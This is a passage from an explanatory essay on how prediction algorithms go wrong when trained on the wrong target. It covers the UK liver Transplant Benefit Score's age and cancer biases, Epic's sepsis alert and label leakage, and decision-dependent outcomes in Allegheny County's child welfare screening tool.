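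But the lifetime figures compare a transplant now with no transplant ever, and a patient who misses one liver stays on the list for the next. Suppose a second suitable liver arrives in two years. If the 60-year-old gets the first one, the 30-year-old will probably still be alive to receive the second, and together they gain nearly 35 years. If the 30-year-old gets the first one, the 60-year-old will probably die before the second arrives, and the total gain is closer to 25 years. In that case, the score's order is better even when the benefit is measured in lifetime years.

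This defence depends on the second liver reaching the younger patient in time, which might not happen because newly listed older patients can keep moving ahead. For people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, time spent waiting does not count towards the score. The British Liver Trust says research found that waiting time did not help meet any of the goals NHSBT considered.

### What happened to younger patients

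Records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh show the same pattern in real patients. They cover 1,808 people assessed between 2002 and 2023 whose disease was severe enough for the waiting list. Researchers combined these records with synthetic data to calculate scores. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 or over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49. Yet the two groups were equally ill according to UKELD, the formula based on a few blood tests that British centres used before 2018, and according to two similar formulas from abroad.

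Nearly all of the difference came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Predicted survival with a transplant was 1,599 days for the older group and 1,573 for the younger, both close to the five-year maximum of about 1,826. Some older patients could score high enough that they would probably be offered a liver before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients had to become urgently ill first.

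Younger patients therefore score lower for two reasons. The five-year limit leaves out most of what they gain from a transplant, and the model predicts that they will survive much longer without one than older patients will. If that prediction is right, older patients are in more danger and there is a good reason to treat them sooner. If it is too optimistic, the prediction error adds to the error caused by the choice of target.

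The prediction is hard to check because most patients get a transplant, and nobody can then observe how long they would have lived without one. Of 1,029 people who joined the list in 2014–15, 74% had a transplant within two years and only 5% were still waiting. So the records contain little direct evidence about survival without a transplant in the later years.

The public learned of the problem mainly from a *Financial Times* investigation in November 2023. As Narayanan and colleagues recount, the investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She found out about the score by accident. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She eventually saw how age affected the score by using a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist. Her doctors knew little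 about the score and could not override it, and there was no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

NHSBT disputed this, replying that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score put them first in the country. Another 285, about two-thirds of the total in this age group, had received one by routes that did not use the score. Trivedi's statement was therefore too strong. However, the reply does not show that younger patients had a fair chance, because it gives no figures for how many were waiting or how ill they had to become before receiving a liver.

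Younger patients were also waiting 156 days longer on average than people over 60, according to a BBC report cited in TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits*. The scheme did not create all of this gap, since younger people already waited longer before 2018, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*.

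### Whether the score measures benefit at all

Narayanan and colleagues go further and argue that the score barely measures benefit. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups of patients live an average of about 4.5 of those years. Because this average varies little between groups, it hardly affects the ranking, and the score mostly reflects how soon each patient would die without a transplant. Yet the main argument for replacing the old formula was that the new score would also account for survival after a transplant.

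The results of NHSBT's own test before launch were consistent with this. The developers took the 1,287 people who joined the list in 2013 and the 629 livers available that year, and simulated who would have received a liver under four rules. Among these, the need rule chose the patient likely to die soonest without a transplant, and the utility rule chose the patient likely to live longest after one.

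| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Total years of patient survival |
|---|---|---|
| Existing scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

NHSBT chose to allocate livers by benefit because that gave the highest total years of life in the simulation. But allocating by need alone prevented just as many deaths and produced 606 of the 681 extra years. The totals come to only about four years per person, which suggests that the simulation also counted only the first five years. If so, it could not have shown what younger patients stood to lose after that.

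### Why a cancer diagnosis raised predicted survival

A different fault in the score affected people with liver cancer. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) reported that patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score in the scheme's first three years. These patients were also 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

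To find out why, the team calculated scores for simulated patients with chronic liver disease, first without cancer and then with it. Adding cancer made an offer less likely because the model predicted that the same patient would live longer without a transplant. Predicted survival without a transplant rose by a factor of 2.08 for a small tumour and 1.49 for a large one.

The link between cancer and longer predicted survival probably comes from using separate models for people with and without cancer; the five-year limit does not explain it. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the patients used to train the cancer model may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Someone whose liver still works fairly well may join the transplant list because of a tumour, and a model trained on many such people could learn to associate cancer with longer survival. Each model could look reasonable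 on its own, so the fault was hard to spot until someone compared their predictions for the same patient.

Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues (2023) defended the score in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a reply to the journal. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, they argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. American data give some support for ranking cancer patients lower. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* concludes that patients without cancer were likely to gain more from a transplant because their livers worked less well. That may justify a lower average rank for people with cancer, but not the result in the simulation, where cancer was added without any change in liver function.

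### Deaths on the list and the case for urgency

The best argument for the scheme is its effect on deaths. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, whose team included the scheme's developers, evaluated it in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Patients also survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplant did not get worse. More livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates on the list became more equal across age groups. On this evidence, the old arrangements had left older patients in more danger, and the score partly corrected that.

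Over a longer period the advantage is less clear. According to the ninety-month review, the share who died or became too ill within a year ranged from 6% to 12% in the years since the scheme began, compared with 10% to 11% before. The pandemic disrupted several of those years. The scheme also introduced the score and national sharing at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement came from sharing livers nationally and a better measure of need.

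There are good reasons to put urgent patients first. They may die before another liver becomes available, while patients who can safely wait may get another chance. Doctors can also predict who will die without a transplant better than how long someone will live after one, as the British Liver Trust notes, and most other countries allocate livers by need. Extending the count from five years to a whole lifetime could put a 30-year-old who can wait ahead of a 60-year-old who will soon die without a transplant.

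But urgency justifies the score's treatment of age only if younger patients really are safer at the same level of illness, and that prediction can barely be tested with the records. Urgency was also not the only stated aim. The five-year limit did little harm if NHSBT mainly wanted to prevent deaths on the list, but if it wanted to gain as many years of life as possible, the limit left out most of the years a young patient could gain.

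### From benefit back to need

NHSBT has revised the score without changing its five-year limit. In October 2022 it re-estimated the models, which Narayanan and colleagues say corrected the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient without cancer was in hospital. Narayanan and colleagues propose three ways to reduce the age bias: collect better data, adjust the ranking so that recipients' ages match an agreed distribution, or drop age from the score. They are wary of dropping age because removing a sensitive feature often doesn't fix a problem caused by the target.

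A full review began in late 2024. In April 2025, patient charities asked the reviewers to reconsider the weight given to age, take quality of life into account and publish the algorithm after independent review (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties.

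In September 2025 the review committee presented draft recommendations for a larger change. *NLOS*, the response from the charity PSC Support, describes a score based on need, with extra points for patients whom it would otherwise disadvantage. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted variable. Patients would be able to appeal and to use a calculator to work out their own priority. To address the short horizon, the committee therefore proposed to stop ranking patients by benefit rather than count it over more years. The new score would openly rank patients by need, which the existing score mostly did already, and would remove much of the direct penalty for being young.

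PSC Support welcomed the plan but asked NHSBT to let centres keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system has proved fair. Doctors had used those livers to help some patients whose scores had left them waiting. The charity had reason to worry about delay, since the review found that NHSBT had not made some agreed changes to the scheme after more than five years.

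Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, told clinicians in December that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe co-wrote the 2023 letter on cancer patients. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as the method for ranking patients on the non-urgent list, and no start date for its replacement appears to have been publicly announced by late 2026.

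## A sepsis alarm trained on how hospitals recorded sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's own organs. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in deaths. But the early signs resemble those of many other illnesses, and no single test confirms the diagnosis.

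Hospitals therefore want software that spots sepsis before their staff do. Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of American hospitals, offers a model that recalculates each patient's risk every 15 to 20 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, the Epic Sepsis Model. The liver score's developers could train on dates of death, which are rarely in doubt. The start of sepsis has no such clear date, so Epic used the time when clinicians began to act. A model trained on that label can do well by detecting cases that doctors already suspect, when a warning is too late to help.

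### What the model learned to predict

Epic developed the first version with data on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems. The model is a form of logistic regression, which gives each fact about a patient a weight and combines the weighted facts into a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital picks a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

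Karandeep Singh, a physician and researcher who helped test Epic's sepsis model, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said this made the model's target the sepsis that clinicians had noticed, dated to when they noticed it.

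This label can be wrong about who had sepsis and when it began. Hospitals bill in different ways, and they probably never billed for sepsis that no doctor recognised, so the training data would list those patients as free of sepsis. If a doctor took six hours to notice the sepsis, the recorded onset would be six hours late, and a warning five hours before it would still come an hour after the sepsis began.

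Some of the model's inputs also depended on clinicians' judgement. Emily Barey of Epic told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, that the model used 50 variables. Many, such as vital signs, describe the patient's body, but the list also included medication orders. An order for antibiotics usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection. Researchers call it label leakage when an input reveals the outcome that a model should predict in advance.

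### How a late alarm can look accurate

Suppose a woman comes to hospital with a cough and a fever, and the hospital has set its threshold at 6.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | She arrives | 2 |
| 10:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood tests | 3 |
| 10:30 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 4 |
| 10:45 | The model takes in the new orders and alerts staff | 9 |
| 11:30 | She meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 9 |

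The doctor suspected sepsis at 10:00, and the patient's treatment was already under way when the model raised its alert at 10:45. A test that includes every score before 11:30 would still count the alert as 45 minutes' warning. If the test included only the scores before 10:00, her highest would be 2 and the model would have missed her.

The usual measure of accuracy for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because each patient has many scores, researchers usually take the highest one before some cutoff time τ:

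M(τ) = max s(t) over all t < τ

AUC(τ) = P(M(τ) for a patient with sepsis > M(τ) for a patient without it)

Here s(t) is the score at time t, and τ can differ between patients. The same model can have a high or a low AUC depending on whether τ comes after the doctor's orders or before them.

### Tests against bills and against clinical criteria

Andrew Wong, Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They identified sepsis by clinical criteria close to those federal health agencies use, not from bills alone, and ignored scores the model gave after sepsis began. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%.

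The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it produced alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, the people an alarm could have helped. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, including those that doctors treated promptly. News coverage often misreported this figure. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* both said that the model found only 7% of the cases clinicians had missed or treated late. The percentage of those cases it found must have been higher.

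Tests against billing or diagnosis codes have tended to give better results. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reported an AUC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals, counting a stay as sepsis if it had a sepsis diagnosis code. Such a code does not record when the sepsis began, so a late alert can count as a correct one. The researchers, who included an Epic employee, noticed this problem and found that the score reached their threshold a median of seven hours after staff had first tested the patient's blood lactate, which doctors often check when they suspect sepsis.

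Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients, but he did not think the company's analysis was wrong. UnitedHealth similarly defended its cost algorithm on the grounds that the model predicted what its developers had trained it to predict.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals, and the target cannot explain all of that variation because it was the same everywhere. A study of nine hospitals, which the university summarised in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other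 problems in very sick patients.

### Scores from before clinicians acted

In the 2021 study, an alert could still count in the model's favour even if it came after a doctor's first orders, as in the invented example. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same medical centre, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) came before the patient met the formal criteria.

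They then calculated the model's accuracy with three different cutoffs and an alert threshold of 6.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than chance once the researchers removed everything that came after the first order. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) gave the lowest figure as 53%, but this came from a milder test that removed only the scores after a blood culture order.

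Leakage could explain the drop, but so could the fact that any model has less data early in a stay. The sepsis patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on file at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. When they moved the cutoff from the time patients met the criteria to the first sign of treatment, the simple model's AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, and the AUC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

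So a model that could not see any orders lost 0.09, and Epic's lost 0.15. The comparison is rough because the two models differed in other ways, but it suggests that more than half of Epic's drop came from having to predict earlier. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, goes too far in claiming that Epic's model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". The simple model's score of 0.51 also suggests that removing doctors' orders from the inputs would not have been enough to produce a useful early alarm.

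An order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. A quarter of the antibiotic orders came more than 11 hours before the patient met the criteria, and some of these were probably for an ordinary infection or an operation. The strictest test may therefore have excluded some useful warnings. But The Hospitalist reported a small study at another hospital that also points to late alerts. The median antibiotic order there came five minutes before the score reached 6.

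### What harm the evidence documents

These studies document missed cases and false alarms but do not count patients who became sicker or died because a hospital used the model. If the alarm misses a case, the patient still gets the care the hospital would have given without the alarm, unless staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance. In the 2021 study, most of the 1,709 people the model missed received timely treatment anyway.

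False alarms take up staff time and may lead staff to ignore later alerts. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the 2026 commentary, which attributes this to workload as well as the model. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could also lead to unnecessary antibiotics or draw attention away from sicker patients. Both harms are plausible, but the study did not measure them. Further evidence may be slow to appear because, as Pew Charitable Trusts notes, no one is required to report cases where faulty AI leads to poor care to a central body.

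Epic objected that the 2021 study set the alert threshold too low for most doctors and nurses, and that hospitals should tune the model before using it. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. The AUC would have been the same, since it does not depend on the threshold. Epic also argued that the model would probably have caught the 183 patients who were treated late. That may be true, but the model raised alerts during about 38 hospital stays for each of those patients.

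Epic's better argument is that some hospitals have had good results. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, a spokesperson cited studies in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% and patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. The death figure is weak evidence because it compares one period with another and, as Dutta and colleagues point out, the study used billing codes to find its sepsis patients. If staff became more alert to sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if care had not improved.

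The evidence on antibiotics is stronger. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients who had sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the following 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial combined Epic's alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist, so it cannot show how much the alert achieved alone. Still, the results show that an alarm may help even if the doctor already suspects sepsis, perhaps by getting the drugs to the patient faster.

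### A new target and a new model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended training the new model on each hospital's own data, and the model relied less on antibiotic orders. Epic also replaced the old target with Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016 that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that this definition did not exist when it developed the first model.

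The second version is much better at ranking patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, it still found AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. The first version did worse at every site, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so performance also depended heavily on the hospital.

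Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States, without showing staff the scores. Across 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3. It did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order. The median warning came 3.4 hours before onset, and staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each true case.

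Even these results may overstate the model's performance, because they use only the highest score from each stay, while staff have to deal with alerts as they come. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 per stay, but 0.62 when predictions were checked hour by hour against whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. In the hourly test, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues had trained it on theirs, and found an AUC of 0.84 in a similar test of individual predictions.

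How much of the improvement came from the new target is unknown, because Epic also changed the inputs and the type of model and added local training in the same release. The health cost study isolated the effect of the label by training three models that differed only in their labels, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison for sepsis.

The new label still depends on what doctors do. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a case, so the model could miss that patient without lowering its measured accuracy.

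A live alert can also prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders can turn the patient into a recorded sepsis case, making the alert look correct. Retraining on such records could amplify the error. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that orders prompted by alerts may have inflated their results, though sepsis rates did not rise after the four health systems switched to the new version. The systems had used the old alarm before, so some of the effect could have been present before the switch.

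Sepsis-3 may date the onset too late as well. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and chose when they would start antibiotics, on average 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Clinicians can probably recognise sepsis more easily in a written case than on a busy ward, but a warning 3.4 hours before that onset could still come later than many would want to start treatment.

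By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### An alarm with better results

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, has stronger evidence of helping patients. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes a two-year study in which TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 people with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics, when an alarm could still speed up treatment. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours.

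The study did not assign alerts at random, so the difference may not be entirely due to TREWS. Clinicians who responded quickly may have had more time, or patients whose sepsis was easier to treat. But staff did pay attention to the system. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that they entered an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases.

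A better target may have contributed to this, but TREWS also differed from Epic's first model in its training data, the hospitals that used it and the support staff received. Its developers worked with nurses and doctors from the start and adjusted for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. TREWS also learns from how clinicians behave over time, so an alarm that uses information about their decisions can still be useful. At clinicians' request, the version in one hospital waited for a sign of organ damage before sending an alert, which may have shortened the warning time.

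## Child welfare screening and outcomes shaped by past decisions

Epic's sepsis labels depended on when clinicians acted, but decisions can also change the outcome itself. In the 1990s, researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015 and found the same pattern with a newer model that doctors could inspect. A hospital that relied on such a model might have sent home asthma patients who needed intensive care.

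This is an example of decision dependency, in which past decisions, such as treating a patient, change the outcomes in the data. The hospital needed to know who would die without intensive treatment, but its records showed who died after whatever treatment they got. This was a problem even though the records were accurate and death was a sensible thing to predict.

Child protection agencies have the same problem when they use old cases to decide which families to investigate. The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016.

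### From a phone call to a score

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate the family (screen in) or not (screen out). State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool matters for the less clear-cut reports. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

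Screeners can look up a family's earlier reports, jail and juvenile probation records, and use of mental health services, but they have little time to interpret them. The tool condenses these records into a score from 1 to 20 for each child. Each score covers 5% of the past cases that the developers used. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives the example of a family with three children who score 5, 10 and 18. The county would treat the whole family as high risk even if the report concerned only the child who scored 5.

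A high or low score sets a default decision about whether to investigate a family, but supervisors can override it and often do. Under the rules described in a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software defaults to screening in a family with a score of 18 or more and a child under 16. It defaults to screening out a family with a score of 12 or less if every child is at least seven. Investigators never see the score.

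### Two targets, then one

The county wants to find children who are being abused or neglected, or soon will be. No dataset reliably records abuse and neglect, because much of it happens in private and goes unreported. The first version of the tool therefore used two proxies. One model predicted whether a court would place the child in foster care within two years if the county investigated. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Screeners saw whichever score was higher.

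The county dropped repeat reports as a prediction target in the second version of the tool, which replaced the first in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' account of the change, gives several reasons. A child can attract many reports because the parents are fighting over custody. Reporting is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts it tends to give Black children high scores. Screeners did not think the families with high scores on this model were the ones to investigate. The scores also added nothing to the placement model's ability to identify children treated in hospital for injuries.

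Since then, the tool has predicted only placement in foster care, which is more serious than another phone call but depends much more on the agency's decisions.

### Danger to the child or conduct of the agency

A child enters foster care only if the county investigates the family, asks for removal and persuades a judge. Two children in equal danger can therefore have different labels because one investigator was stricter, or because one family got help that let the child stay home. The ACLU objects that the tool predicts the agency's future actions, which makes it hard to say what an accurate prediction means.

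In 2019 the county responded to this objection by arguing that placement is "reasonably independent" of the child welfare system, because a judge decides and lawyers represent the parents, the child and the county. This is only a partial answer, because a judge can refuse a removal that the agency wants but cannot remove a child whose family the agency never brought to court.

Vaithianathan and colleagues concede "valid concerns" that the tool predicts the system's response instead of the underlying danger. To check, they linked the scores to records from the children's hospital that most local children use. The table compares the odds of later hospital visits for children with a high-risk referral and for other children. A value of 1 means no difference.

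| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

Evidence from outside the agency shows that the scores carry some information about harm, but the link is weaker for Black children in every row. This could be because the agency removed Black children from less dangerous homes, which would make removal a poorer sign of danger. It could also have other causes, such as less accurate predictions for Black children.

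The developers included cancer as a check because neglect does not cause it, so the scores should not predict it. They saw no strong link and concluded that the tool identifies only the risk of abuse-related injuries. That conclusion is too strong, because for non-Black children the odds ratio for cancer was slightly higher than the one for injury from abuse, and its 95% confidence interval (1.16 to 2.43) excludes 1. Childhood cancer is rare, so this result may be due to chance, but high scores may also partly reflect which children use hospitals more.

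### Risk under past decisions and risk without action

Write T = 1 if the county investigated a family and T = 0 if it did not. Let Y(1) be what happens to the child after an investigation and Y(0) what happens without one. For each family, the records contain only one of the two:

Y = T · Y(1) + (1 − T) · Y(0)

A model trained on all past cases learns E[Y | X], which here is the risk under past decisions. A screener deciding whether it is safe to leave a family alone needs E[Y(0) | X], the risk if the county takes no action. Substituting the first equation gives Y(0) − Y = T · (Y(0) − Y(1)), and taking averages gives

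E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | X] = π(X) · E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X, T = 1]

where π(X) is the share of such families that the county investigated. The model's error is therefore that share multiplied by the average harm each investigation prevented. It is largest for families whom the county nearly always investigated and helped a great deal. It is zero if investigations never made a difference.

Nobody can observe Y(0) for an investigated family, but under certain assumptions one can estimate it from similar families whom the county screened out:

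E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) states three assumptions. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) uses nearly the same ones to test code written by language models.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision the county actually made, and that a decision about one family does not affect another. Exchangeability means that, among families with the same features, the decision to investigate was unrelated to what would have happened without an investigation. Positivity means that every kind of family had some chance of being screened out.

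Exchangeability is the hardest assumption to believe, and researchers cannot prove it from the data. A screener may hear fear in a caller's voice and investigate, while screening out another family with identical records. The screened-out families would then be safer than their records suggest, and the estimate of risk without an investigation would be too low. Coston and colleagues reduced this problem by including the type of allegation and the screener's ratings of risk and danger among the features.

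The tool's first version included a model of repeat reports that estimated the risk of another report if the county screened the family out, which was close to the right quantity. The second version's developers trained their placement model on only the 45,801 of 82,211 records in which the county had investigated. That model estimates E[Y | X, T = 1], the chance that a child enters foster care once the county has investigated.

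This differs from both risks in the subtraction above, and it still depends on past decisions. If investigators found a family in trouble and arranged services that kept the child at home, the child is labeled "not placed". Similar families may then get low scores, and the county may screen them out and never offer them the same services. The developers could not have solved this by training on screened-out families, because a child whom nobody investigates does not enter foster care, whatever is happening at home.

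### When help makes a family look safe

Suppose an agency has dealt with two groups of 1,000 families each. The outcome is whether a child comes to serious harm within a year, and the records capture it perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families the agency investigated | 900 | 200 |
| Harmed if the agency investigates | 5% | 10% |
| Harmed if it does not | 40% | 15% |
| Children harmed, according to the records | 85 | 140 |
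| Recorded risk | 8.5% | 14% |

Group A is in much more danger than group B, but its recorded risk is lower because the agency has investigated most of its families and helped them effectively. The formula gives an error of 0.9 × 35, or 31.5 percentage points, for group A and 0.2 × 5, or 1 point, for group B.

The agency can still carry out 1,100 investigations. If it ranks families by recorded risk, it investigates all of group B and 100 families in group A, and 465 children come to harm, compared with 225 under the old decisions. If it ranks families by risk without action, it investigates all of group A and 100 families in group B, and 195 children come to harm. Using the model of recorded risk would more than double the number of children harmed, even though the model passes every ordinary test on the old data.

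Retraining the model would not fix the ranking permanently. After a year of the bad ranking, the recorded risk would be 36.5% for group A and 10% for group B, so a new model would rank group A first. The agency would help group A again, lowering that group's recorded risk, and the next model would rank group B first. This feedback loop makes the ranking alternate instead of steadily amplifying the error. It also undermines the remedy, because once the agency investigates every family in a group, that group has no screened-out families left to learn from.

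### Evaluation against outcomes nobody saw

Coston and colleagues looked for this error in Allegheny County's records of more than 30,000 calls. They trained two models to predict the risk of a new report within six months. The first was trained on all the calls, to predict risk under past decisions, and the second on only the screened-out calls, to predict risk without an investigation.

Comparing the two fairly is difficult because the outcome without an investigation is missing for every investigated family. The researchers estimated the average as the mean, over all calls, of

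ŝ₀(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] · (Y − ŝ₀(X))

where ŝ₀(X) is a prediction of the risk without action. For an investigated family, the second term is zero and the estimate is just the prediction. For a screened-out family, it adds the prediction's actual error, with more weight if the county rarely screened out such families. The method is called doubly robust because, under the three assumptions, it works if either the predictions ŝ₀ or the estimated investigation rates π are right. The same idea gives estimates of calibration and of the share of high-risk cases a model finds.

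They first tried it on simulated data, where they knew each person's outcome both with and without treatment. The ordinary test rated the model of recorded risk higher, although the other model was better at predicting risk without treatment. The doubly robust test gave the closest estimates of the models' true performance.

The county's data showed the same pattern. When tested against recorded outcomes, the model trained on all calls looked better and well calibrated, while the model trained on screened-out calls seemed to exaggerate the risk. The doubly robust test reversed this result and showed that the model trained on all calls underestimated the risk for both Black and White families. Testing against recorded outcomes also made the better model, the one trained on screened-out calls, look badly calibrated by race, because the county had investigated Black families more often and so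 reduced more of their recorded risk.

No one can confirm from real data which test was right, so the researchers also checked how well the models identified children who later entered foster care. If half of all calls were screened in, which is about the actual rate, the model trained on all calls would have screened in just over 50% of these children, compared with 73% for the other model. The model trained on all calls predicted placement with an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while the other model had an AUC of 0.62.

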